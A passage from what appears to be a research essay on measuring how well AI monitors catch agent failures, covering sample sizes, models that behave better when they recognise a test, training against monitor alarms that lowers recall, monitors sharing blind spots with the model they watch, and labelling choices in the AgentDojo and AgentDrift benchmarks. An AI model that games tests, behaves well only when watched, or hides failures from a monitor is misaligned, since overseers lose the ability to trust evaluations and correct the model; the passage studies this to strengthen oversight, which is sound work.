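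Security teams face a similar problem when software and malware change. For AI systems, frequent updates also limit how much evidence anyone can collect. Estimating the invented company's recall for test gaming to within five points would take about 360 cases, which means collecting about 400,000 sessions. If the company runs 100,000 sessions a month and updates its agents monthly, each version will produce only a quarter of the sessions needed. Running a new monitor on old sessions is easy and worthwhile, but a new agent may fail in ways that don't appear in those sessions.

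Unlike a tumour, an AI model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In security, some malware similarly stays inactive when it detects an analyst's test environment. If a model avoided deliberate misbehaviour during tests but still made honest mistakes, the evaluation would measure recall mainly for mistakes. This effect is hypothetical and has not been measured for any monitor discussed here. An evaluator could look for signs of it by comparing the model's failure rates on the same tasks in obvious tests and in realistic sessions.

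Training a model to avoid alarms could also invalidate a monitor's earlier results, even if the model never learns to hide anything. Suppose the company penalises its agents whenever the monitor catches a failure, and this training eliminates 90% of the failures the monitor would catch but none of those it would miss. The 244 detected failures fall to about 24, while the 156 missed ones remain. Total failures drop from 400 to about 180, a real improvement, but the drop in alarms would overstate it, and recall falls from 61% to 13%.

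These figures are invented, but fraud investigators can face the same selection effect when they block the schemes they recognise and only unfamiliar ones remain. If a model also learned to disguise its failures, recall would fall further. A company can protect itself by keeping a separate monitor and a set of labelled failures out of training.

A monitor built from a similar model may also share the monitored model's blind spots. If both misclassify a dangerous command as harmless, the agent may run it and the monitor may approve. Abbasi and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. A Llama 3.3 model generated the AgentDrift sessions, and AlignmentCheck did better on them with Llama than with Claude. Llama's advantage was 0.043 AUROC larger than on AgentDojo, which Llama didn't generate. This suggests that familiarity with the data can improve a monitor's results on a synthetic benchmark,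 although the two models also differ in ability. It doesn't show that similar models miss the same failures. To measure that, an evaluator would need to compare the failures missed by monitors from several model families.

Many AI failures have no settled reference test. Fraud investigators have a related difficulty because victims don't notice or report every case, but a disputed payment gives them something concrete to investigate. For AI agents, even an automatic check depends on someone's definition of failure. AgentDojo includes attacks meant to stop an agent from completing its task. Under these attacks, it counts the agent as hijacked whenever the task remains unfinished, even if the agent was incapable of completing it. Such attacks account for 101 of the 2,294 hijacked runs that Abbasi and colleagues used.

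The definition of a normal case can matter even more. When the team counted only runs without an attack as normal, their logistic regression from AgentDrift had an AUROC of 0.473 on AgentDojo. Adding 4,987 failed attacks to the normal cases raised it to 0.626. The detector's scores hadn't changed, but the AUROC rose because the detector had given the failed attacks lower scores than ordinary work.
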